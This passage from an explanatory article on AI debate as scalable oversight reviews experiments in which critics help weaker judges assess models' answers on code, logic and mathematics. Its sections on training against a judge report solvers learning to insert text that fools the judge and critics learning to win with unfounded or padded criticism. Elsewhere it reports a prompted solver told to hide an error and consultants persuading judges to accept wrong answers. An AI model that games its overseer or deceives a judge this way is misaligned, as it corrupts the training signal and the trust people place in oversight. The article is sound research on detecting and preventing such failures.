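They needed no new arguments. They asked the debater model each question directly, with the text if there was one, and recorded its answer. From the existing transcripts, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant was defending that answer. This discarded half of the consultancies, and in most of the discarded ones the consultant was defending a wrong answer. Every debate already had a defender of each answer, so for open debate they only had to label one of them as the protagonist, which leaves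 debate's overall accuracy unchanged.

Wrong consultants fooled judges more often in the open version. The open transcripts are a subset of the assigned ones, so the effect must come from which cases remain. The remaining questions may be harder, and a model may also argue more convincingly for a wrong answer when it takes that answer to be right.

Oversight matters most when the model chose the wrong answer, because a judge who agrees then rewards an error. In open consultancy, the judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether or not it was correct. In open debate, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

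This advantage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. When *q*, the probability that the model chooses correctly, is high, open accuracy depends mostly on the questions the model answered correctly, so debate can catch more errors and still score lower.

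On the tasks without hidden text, where *q* was 0.84, losing one percentage point on right answers lowers overall accuracy by 0.84 points, while gaining one point on wrong answers raises it by only 0.16. To break even, debate has to gain 5.25 points on wrong answers for every point it loses on right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, where *q* was 0.88, it has to gain 7.3.

Accuracy can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones in open consultancy, and 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in open debate. With *q* at 0.84, accuracy is higher in consultancy (78.8%) than in debate (76.8%). But 14.5% of the answers the judge accepts in consultancy are wrong, compared with 8.7% in debate. Youden's *J*, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.1 for consultancy and 0.4 for debate.

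Some of debate's disadvantage comes from its rules. When the protagonist is right, its opponent must still defend the wrong answer and will sometimes persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose which answer to defend, so that they can agree. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' later experiments has this choice.

### Extra rounds, better speeches and stronger debaters

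Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, even though the two sides in a one-round debate write at the same time and so cannot reply to each other. This was true even on tasks without hidden text, where finding the flaw in an opponent's reasoning ought to matter most. The result extends a finding from QuALITY to such tasks. Letting one debater speak second, after seeing the other's latest speech, made no significant difference either.

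Judges also tended to favour an answer because it came first or second, more so in debates than under the other methods. The researchers randomised the order, so this bias doesn't systematically favour right or wrong answers, but it does mean that an answer's position, rather than the arguments, decided some verdicts.

Selecting the best of four drafts had no clear effect on accuracy. Researchers use such selection to approximate training with less compute, since both push a model towards persuasive arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard this result, and the one for extra rounds, as mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. The selection was fairly weak, however, because the debater model picked among its own four drafts, whereas Khan and colleagues had a separate model choose among 16.

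To compare debaters more directly, the researchers had five of them debate one another for a single round: the four models, plus Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-four selection. From 512 pairings judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro they calculated Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. The expected probability that debater *i* beats debater *j* is

$$\hat{\omega}_{i} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_j - E_i)/500}},$$

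where *E* is a debater's rating. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 61% of the time.

On the hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher ratings led the judge to the right answer more often. On the tasks without hidden text, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less. The researchers attribute this to the judge's dependence on the debaters, since a judge who cannot see the text has to rely on what they say, while one who sees everything can partly ignore them. All five debaters won more easily when defending the right answer. That advantage grew slightly with skill on the hidden-text tasks but showed no clear trend on the others. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that stronger debaters alone will make debate work on tasks without hidden text.

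The ratings may also reflect the judge's bias. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models rate their own family's style more highly. Results were broadly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better.

### Prompted models from 2024

No humans served as judges. The debaters and consultants followed instructions to argue for an answer, but none had trained against a judge. In theory, debate can be relied on for accurate verdicts only after training has taught both sides to debate well. Trained debaters might use later rounds to attack each other's claims more effectively, or find better ways to deceive. Developers had also fine-tuned the models to be honest, which may have weakened the side defending the wrong answer and made debate look safer than it is.

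The models are now old, and later work has not settled the question. Elasky and colleagues found clear gains on code and logic when nothing was hidden from the judge, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports results consistent with the mixed ones Kenton and colleagues got without hidden text.

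## Critics for code, logic and mathematics when the judge sees everything

When the judge sees everything, a critic can help only by pointing out an error the judge would otherwise miss. Debate gave little or no benefit under these conditions in the 2024 experiment on nine tasks. The group that later reported clear gains also failed at first.

### The February 2026 result

Elasky and Nakasako had models write their own answers to BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. In some debates, a critic examined one model's solution. In others, two models each wrote a solution and argued about both, and the judge could rule that both were right or both wrong.

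Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, a judge who saw only the solutions did at least as well as one who also read the arguments. Debate did worst with the GPT-5 models on programming tasks with two proposers, where the judge approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% with no arguments. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time with debate and 62% with consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

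In May, Elasky and colleagues instead attributed the 90% to a faulty answer key. Their review of all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks flagged problems in 646. One task calls for a series whose length matches the number of days in a date range, counting both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that is ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten values and the judge approved them, but the approval counted as a mistake because the programs failed the test.

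Faulty tests can't explain the whole result. The February experiment had already used a partly repaired version of the tasks. Debate also lost on ARC-AGI puzzles, which have an exact solution, by 72.6% to 78.0% with the GPT-5 models and a single proposer. It won there, by 80.1% to 75.0%, only when the debaters and consultants chose each speech from four drafts.

For the May experiments, the group used stronger models and harder tasks with more reliable answer keys. They also dropped the two-proposer format, because debaters whose own final answers decided the outcome had no incentive to engage with each other. Because the group made these changes at the same time, it is hard to say which one reversed the result.

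### Proposer, critic, judge

The group kept the format in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic can agree or disagree with it. The critic is a copy of the proposer's model and chooses a side before the speeches begin. The two then write two rounds of speeches, simultaneously in each round, and neither can change sides. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

Elasky and colleagues compared this with three shorter formats. In full consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In the "answer-only" format, the judge sees only the problem and the solution, so this format is the judge-alone baseline here. In the "one-critique" format, the judge also sees the critic's opening statement but no further speeches.

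The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, where the solution must match a hidden grid exactly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate minus consultancy, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +0.140 |
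| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +0.140 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +0.157 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +0.014 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.002 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two are not, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points. The judge's own skill at the task doesn't explain the split, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited. The extra computation a critic requires doesn't explain it either. On code, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic made no detectable difference for the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered the Qwen3-4B judge's score from 0.694 to 0.638.

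In one of the programming problems, a critic helped the judge find an error in the proposer's program. The program had to construct a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, for a tree with one root and *n* − 1 leaves, but the program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case neither debater had run. The program accepted the request although the smallest possible sum is 5, so the judge rejected the solution.

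Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94–99% of problems. The researchers estimated that a full debate between the Gemini models cost $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for a single critique. Rebuttals may still matter in other settings, since adding one helped when Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics against a deliberately weakened judge.

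### Which errors the critic removed

The table gives the judge's wrong approvals, the more damaging error in training, followed by its wrong rejections, both as percentages of all answers.

| Pairing | Answer only | Full consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini, logic | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus, logic | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
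| gpt-oss, code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

Compared with consultancy, debate cut wrong approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings and barely changed wrong rejections. For the larger Qwen pairing, whose proposer was wrong on about 26% of problems, this means the judge approved roughly a third of the wrong programs under debate, compared with roughly three fifths under consultancy.

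As an answer-only judge, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. Debate nearly eliminated those rejections but raised wrong approvals from 16.0% to 18.5%, so the critic would not have helped a developer worried mainly about rewarding wrong answers.

The critics objected to a correct answer in 0.8–1.7% of logic cases, but in 3.0–10.7% of code cases. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a false objection can pass as a true one. A made-up rule for a puzzle usually conflicts with the worked examples, while a mistaken trace through a program looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it. In one case the critic's trace left out a line that lowered a counter, so it concluded that a correct program gave the wrong output. It repeated the trace after the proposer had pointed out the omission.

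### The proposed rule

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the answer-only judge (a positive critic-judge gap) and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

They contrast the first condition with the generation-verification gap, which was positive in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed. The table below gives both gaps, calculated from the published counts of critic errors, and shows how much a single critique improved on the answer-only judge.

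| Pairing | Generation-verification gap, percentage points | Critic-judge gap, macro-F1 | Gain from one critique, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 28 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Opus, logic | 18 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B, code | 16 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| gpt-oss, code | 12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B, code | 11 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

A positive generation-verification gap is easy to achieve. A critic that approved everything would be right as often as the proposer, so its gap would be zero, and any useful ability to spot errors would make the gap positive. The three successes did have larger gaps than the two failures, but the margin is narrow (16 points against 12) and nobody set a cut-off in advance.

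Rerunning the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge separates the two explanations better. The stronger judge left the generation-verification gap unchanged, but it raised the answer-only score from 0.661 to 0.801 and reduced the gain from one critique from 0.185 to 0.046, as the critic-judge gap predicts.

Changing the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for an input on which the program fails. The 35B judge sometimes invented one. In one debate it marked a correct program as wrong for overwriting the end of a list, although the preceding line prevented this. With a simpler prompt, its answer-only score rose to 0.746 and the gain from one critique fell to 0.101. The score with a critique was 0.846 or 0.847 with either judge and either prompt. The full-debate gain over consultancy fell from 0.140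 in the original experiment to 0.073 with the simpler prompt, so about half of the original gain arose because the original prompt lowered the baseline. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 0.019 and no longer significant.

As evidence for the second condition, Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done its own work, for example by tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule. Among correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairings did their own work 78–100% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies and 67% of answer-only cases, but in only 31% of debates and 16% of one-critique cases. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 61% without a critic, and 53% and 25% with one.

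In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table of checks that wrongly showed the program handling zero as a special case, and it approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

### How well the rule holds up

Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis supported by five pairings. They found it after seeing the results, and the three pairings that satisfied it were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the same split. Later papers nevertheless cite the rule as an established finding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, describes debate without hidden evidence as helping only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge.

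In each of the five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the pairings can't separate their effects. Testing the second condition would require pairing a good critic with a passive judge, or a poor critic with a careful one. The gpt-oss results give some reason to doubt that condition, because adding a critique made the judge check far less often, yet its macro-F1 fell only from about 0.79 to 0.77. No human checked the transcript reviews, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a fall from 67% to 16% is probably too large to be an artefact of the reviewing.

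The June update of *When does debate help a weak judge* provides more awkward evidence, reporting the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) separately for when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Pairing | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B/20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
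| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The update concludes that the judges probably rubber-stamped the critic's verdict for the most part. This is hard to reconcile with the high checking rates, especially since the larger Qwen pairing had the largest drop, even though its judge supposedly checked nearly everything. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, which may explain part of the conflict. "Rubber-stamping" is also too strong, since a judge who always copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. And critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge might have erred anyway.

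If judges do mostly follow the critic, the first half of the rule is true almost by definition. A judge who copied every verdict would have the critic's score, so its gain over the answer-only judge would equal the critic-judge gap. In the three successful pairings, the two numbers are almost the same. If the judge is mostly copying, a developer could skip it and use the critic's verdict directly. For the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's macro-F1 works out to about 0.86, slightly above the 0.846 that the judge reached with its help. Keeping the judge makes sense if the critic might be dishonest, but these experiments did not include dishonest critics.

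In every pairing, the critic and judge also came from the same model family. A commenter on the post noted that such a judge may understand the critic's arguments unusually well, but may also share its blind spots. The researchers thought shared blind spots were the more likely effect and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

The May paper left out mathematics because the answer key covers only the final number. In trial debates, models reached correct answers through unjustified steps. A critic who finds a real gap in such a proof is marked wrong because the final number is right. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge* reports the same pattern on recent olympiad problems, which the researchers collected to check whether the models had memorised the answers.

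The June update nevertheless added three sets of olympiad-level mathematics problems. It reports macro-F1 for eight pairings and all four formats. The last two columns below compare full debate with each baseline.

| Task and pairing | Answer only | Full consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Debate minus consultancy | Debate minus answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +0.140 | +0.187 |
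| Logic, Opus | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +0.158 | +0.152 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +0.141 | +0.172 |
| Code, gpt-oss | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.002 | +0.010 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +0.155 | +0.049 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +0.064 | −0.004 |
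| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +0.034 | −0.050 |

On logic and code, the choice of baseline hardly matters. Debate beats both baselines by a wide margin in the first three rows of the table, but does not beat either by much in the next two.

On mathematics, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. The update counts gpt-oss as a success because debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer. For the smallest Qwen pairing, debate scored slightly higher than consultancy but 5 points lower than showing the answer alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's gain was 0.155 over consultancy but only about a third of that, 0.049, over the answer alone.

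The reason is that consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer, lowered the judge's score by 0.068 to 0.106 in all three mathematics pairings. The researchers read transcripts and found that these defences led judges to agree with wrong answers far more often. Much of debate's apparent benefit on mathematics therefore came from undoing the harm caused by the proposer's speeches.

A developer who wants labels for training doesn't have to show the judge those speeches. The answer-only judge also uses the least compute, so it is the better baseline for deciding whether to add a critic. Against that baseline, full debate clearly helped in three of the eight rows and probably in a fourth, the larger Qwen pairing on mathematics. A single critique gave similar results and avoided the loss for the smallest pairing, where the later speeches lowered the score from 0.625 to 0.575.

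### Michael's objections

Julian Michael, who had led the earlier debates between people about hidden stories, objected that macro-F1 favours evenly divided verdicts. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so the measure could make debate look better even if neither format gave the judge any information.

The researchers replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Its judge approved 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random approval at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in approval rates could account for about 0.011 of the 0.141 gain.

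They also gave results in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Like Youden's *J*, it gives no credit for guessing. Debate's gain over consultancy was 14.0 percentage points for Gemini, 13.1 for Opus and 14.3 for the larger Qwen pairing on code, close to the macro-F1 figures. On mathematics it was 5.8 points for gpt-oss and 6.3 for the larger Qwen pairing. All five gains were significant, as were the corresponding gains in *J*.

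The reply answers the main worry, but Michael's point applies to one row. For the larger Qwen pairing on mathematics, the gain is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. All three gains are measured against consultancy, so they don't inform the comparison with the answer-only judge.

Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't adversarial, so the method looked to him like a "scaffolded grader" rather than debate. He thought the adversarial setting was the one worth testing, because scalable oversight has to work on models that may try to mislead the judge. The researchers accepted the description and said they intended to train models under both adversarial and cooperative rules. In their cooperative version, the proposer and critic would gain or lose reward when they disagreed, get nothing when they rightly agreed, and both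 lose reward when they agreed on a wrong answer.

The critics had no reward at stake and had instructions to assess the solution fairly, so the experiments measure how much an apparently honest and more capable checker can help. They provide only limited evidence about oversight of an untrustworthy model.

### The two-part audit

The researchers recommend checking both halves of the rule before using debate to label answers. The first check is to compare the critic's macro-F1 with that of the answer-only judge on a small sample of the intended tasks whose correct verdicts are known. If the critic has no advantage, more speeches are unlikely to help. The second is to run some short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or merely repeats them.

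The first step takes little effort and uses the more demanding baseline, so it would guard against comparing debate only with consultancy. It has to use the actual prompts, since simplifying the judge's instructions was enough to shrink the gap in the Qwen experiment. But it also needs reliable labels, which are scarce for the research plans and long projects the group ultimately has in mind. Whether the audit predicts results on new tasks is a separate question.

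An audit also captures only the critic's behavior at the time, which training can change. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it when the judge rejected them. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but it rarely did so by the late stages.

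## Training against a weak judge on mathematics

A method that adds little to single verdicts may still be valuable in training, because training changes the solver as well as the critic. Tests of single verdicts use answers from a solver that has learned nothing about the judge. During training, the solver produces more of whatever the judge approves, so a mistake that the judge rarely made because few answers triggered it can become its most common one.

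Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a judge rules correctly on 90% of ordinary answers but approves anything written in a particular style. If 1% of answers have the style, the judge is right 89.6% of the time. A critic that cancels the effect of the style raises this to 90%, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. But training rewards the style, and once every answer has it, the judge is right only half of the time. The same critic then raises the judge's accuracy by 40 percentage points.

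Elasky and colleagues' tests on code and logic did not cover the value of debate in training. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters but assigned them the answers to defend, so training could improve only the arguments.

Other research supports the distinction between the two kinds of test. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned small judges to imitate a larger one. Judges that reasoned before scoring imitated it only slightly better than judges that scored immediately, but the two had very different effects in training. When models were trained against the judges that didn't reason, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from the larger judge fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well with both, but largely because they had learned to mislead the larger judge too. Lyu, Zhao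 and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, likewise found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether a model would learn to exploit it.

### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published an experiment that trained a solver with and without a critic. The problems, split evenly between training and validation, resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number. The solver is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed. The judge can solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the capability gap opens during training.

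For each problem, the solver writes a solution and the critic responds to it. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample eight verdicts from the judge, and the solver's reward, *r*, is the share in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

One model plays both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role and reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge can see. About half of each training batch trains the solver, and the other half trains the critic. Debate takes longer to reach its best accuracy, partly because of this split and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability.

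Kenton and colleagues compared debate to training against the same judge without a critic, and to training on the true answers. Training on the true answers serves as a ceiling, since a developer who had them would not need a judge.

In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that, after training, a developer would keep the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the exchange. They therefore don't require the critic to be fair or even truthful, as long as its attacks lead to better solutions. Most debate experiments instead measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict.

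### What the 45% measures

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Debate's gain of 2.1 percentage points recovers 45% of the gap measured from the run without a critic. Measured from the judge's score of 66.7%, training without a critic already recovers 56% of the gap, and debate raises this to 76%. The 45% is the better measure of what the critic added, but it isn't comparable with the figures from weak-to-strong training, which are measured from the weak model's own score.

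The share of the gap closed by the 2.1-point gain is also uncertain, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling's true value were at the lower end of its interval, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

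Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak for much of the remaining training. The researchers consider this difference more important than the 2.1 points. Finding the peak requires the correct answers, so a developer without them would not know when to stop training.

### How the judge failed

The solver trained without a critic learned to add text that influenced the judge without improving the mathematics. About 90% of its answers contained one form of this text by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

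The judge also tended to retrace the solver's steps and accept its assumptions. In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. Letter 8 is done by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch. That left only the question of which of the first seven letters remained, giving 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is

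$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The judge repeated the solver's assumption and approved the answer. A critic could have exposed the error in a sentence.

To track such failures, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct and *m* the share that the judge approves. If the judge approves a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the coefficient works out to

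$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}.$$

The first factor is Youden's *J*. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0.

Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 answers are correct. At first the judge approves 630 of the correct answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 84%, its MCC is 0.61 and the average reward is 0.72. Later it approves 690 of the correct answers and 270 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.96 and accuracy falls only to 72%, but the MCC drops to 0.20. The judge now hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the solver gains little by solving problems correctly.

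In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. A developer without the true answers couldn't calculate the MCC and would see only the reward, which rises both when the solver improves and when it exploits the judge. The developer would have to rely on the training method to keep the judge informative, based on experiments like this one where the answers are known.

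The researchers repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. With true answers as the reward, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was smaller when the reward came from a judge. The researchers infer that a judge's weaknesses recur from problem to problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. This may explain why models learn to exploit a judge so easily. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool might therefore affect training on all the rest.

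### Changing the judge and the critic

In a second experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems on its own. They compared training without a critic, training with one critique, and training with a critique followed by the solver's rebuttal. The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst without a critic, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had made no difference because one critique was enough to keep the verdicts stable.

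With the rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the standard judge's accuracy with a single critique. Its MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for maintaining accuracy than the starting level. If so, a test of single verdicts before training measures the less important quantity. However, the experiment changed only how much the judge could reason, not what it knew, so a judge that doesn't understand the subject might not benefit in the same way.

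The critic needed restrictions in every version. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, it won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge apparently favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, with similar results. But a limit that blocks empty criticism can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic's late arguments mixed real objections with quibbles about the wording of the problem, and against the weakened judge it relied mostly on false claims. Kenton and colleagues believe the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

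Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could do better if its reward depended on the truth. They held the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using true labels. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its mind.

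This result bears on whether the critic-judge gap predicts when oversight will help. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions but had difficulty passing that knowledge to the judge. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, so the experiment can't show how much knowledge was lost, but it suggests that measuring the critic alone would overestimate its value.

Two attempts to help the judge without a critic failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it saw only one. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. The second result is weak evidence against checkable steps as a predictor, at least when the steps are only formatting, because dividing a solution into short steps doesn't give anyone a reason to look for the false one.

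Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to hide an error in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than without this instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak, with or without a critic. The reward favoured correct solutions strongly enough to override the prompt. However, an instruction is easy to unlearn, and the researchers describe the test as mild compared with one on a model that learned a deceptive habit in training.

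### A critic that misled the judge

Another group ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as solver and critic on the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. The group compared training on true answers, training without a critic, and two forms of debate. The critic spoke once in the shorter form, and the longer form added a reply from the solver and a second turn for the critic.

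With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods produced similar results. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could help little. The comparison comes from a single random seed.

But the critic also learned to mislead the judge. In the longer debates with the weak judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions in response to harsh, unfounded criticism. The same happened more gradually with the Qwen judge. The accuracy of the solutions nevertheless continued to rise.

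These two findings are compatible because the training algorithm compared several attempts at the same problem and subtracted their average reward from each attempt's reward. A judge that became harsher towards all of them therefore did no harm on that account alone. If the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average. Approving wrong solutions is more dangerous because it can train the solver to favor false but persuasive answers. In the Gemini experiment, the judge failed in this way when the solver was trained against it without a critic.

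Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of task as a key difference between the two experiments. Before training, the Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH, at both solving problems and judging solutions. They think this is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which lowered its accuracy and left room for improvement. The problems Kenton and colleagues used were hard enough for the solver without such a limit.

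Training against a solver that is nearly always right could plausibly encourage a critic to mislead. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that only exposes real errors can win 5% of the time, and it can win more often only by getting correct solutions rejected. If the solver is right 73% of the time, honest criticism can win 27% of the time, so the critic gains more from learning to find real errors.

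But this can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in the Gemini experiment also dominated the game until the researchers limited its words, even though the model was far from mastering the problems. Limiting the Qwen model's reasoning may also have mattered, since a critic with little room to search for an error has more reason to bluff. The other group blamed the rules, under which the critic earns nothing for agreeing and speaks last. Yet the critic in the main Gemini experiment also spoke last and had the same incentive, so the rules alone don't explain the difference either.

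The model's near-mastery of the task may do more to explain why the solver in the Qwen experiment kept improving without a critic. Lyu and colleagues saw solvers exploit the judge only on hard problems, where an answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. On easy problems, correct answers already earn the reward, so solvers gain less from fooling the judge. On a task the model has nearly mastered, researchers would therefore see little of the failure that debate is supposed to prevent, but they would still see the critic misbehave. The two experiments also differ in their models, training algorithms and length limits. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to train the same pair of models on both easy and hard problems, with and without a word limit for the critic.

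### Sampling as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to compare rules. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), it generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then calculated which solutions a solver optimized to win would choose. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. Each question cost about $500.

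The calculation imitates drawing *n* solutions at random, with repetition, and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. If *N* solutions are ranked from lowest score to highest, the probability of choosing the one in position *k* is

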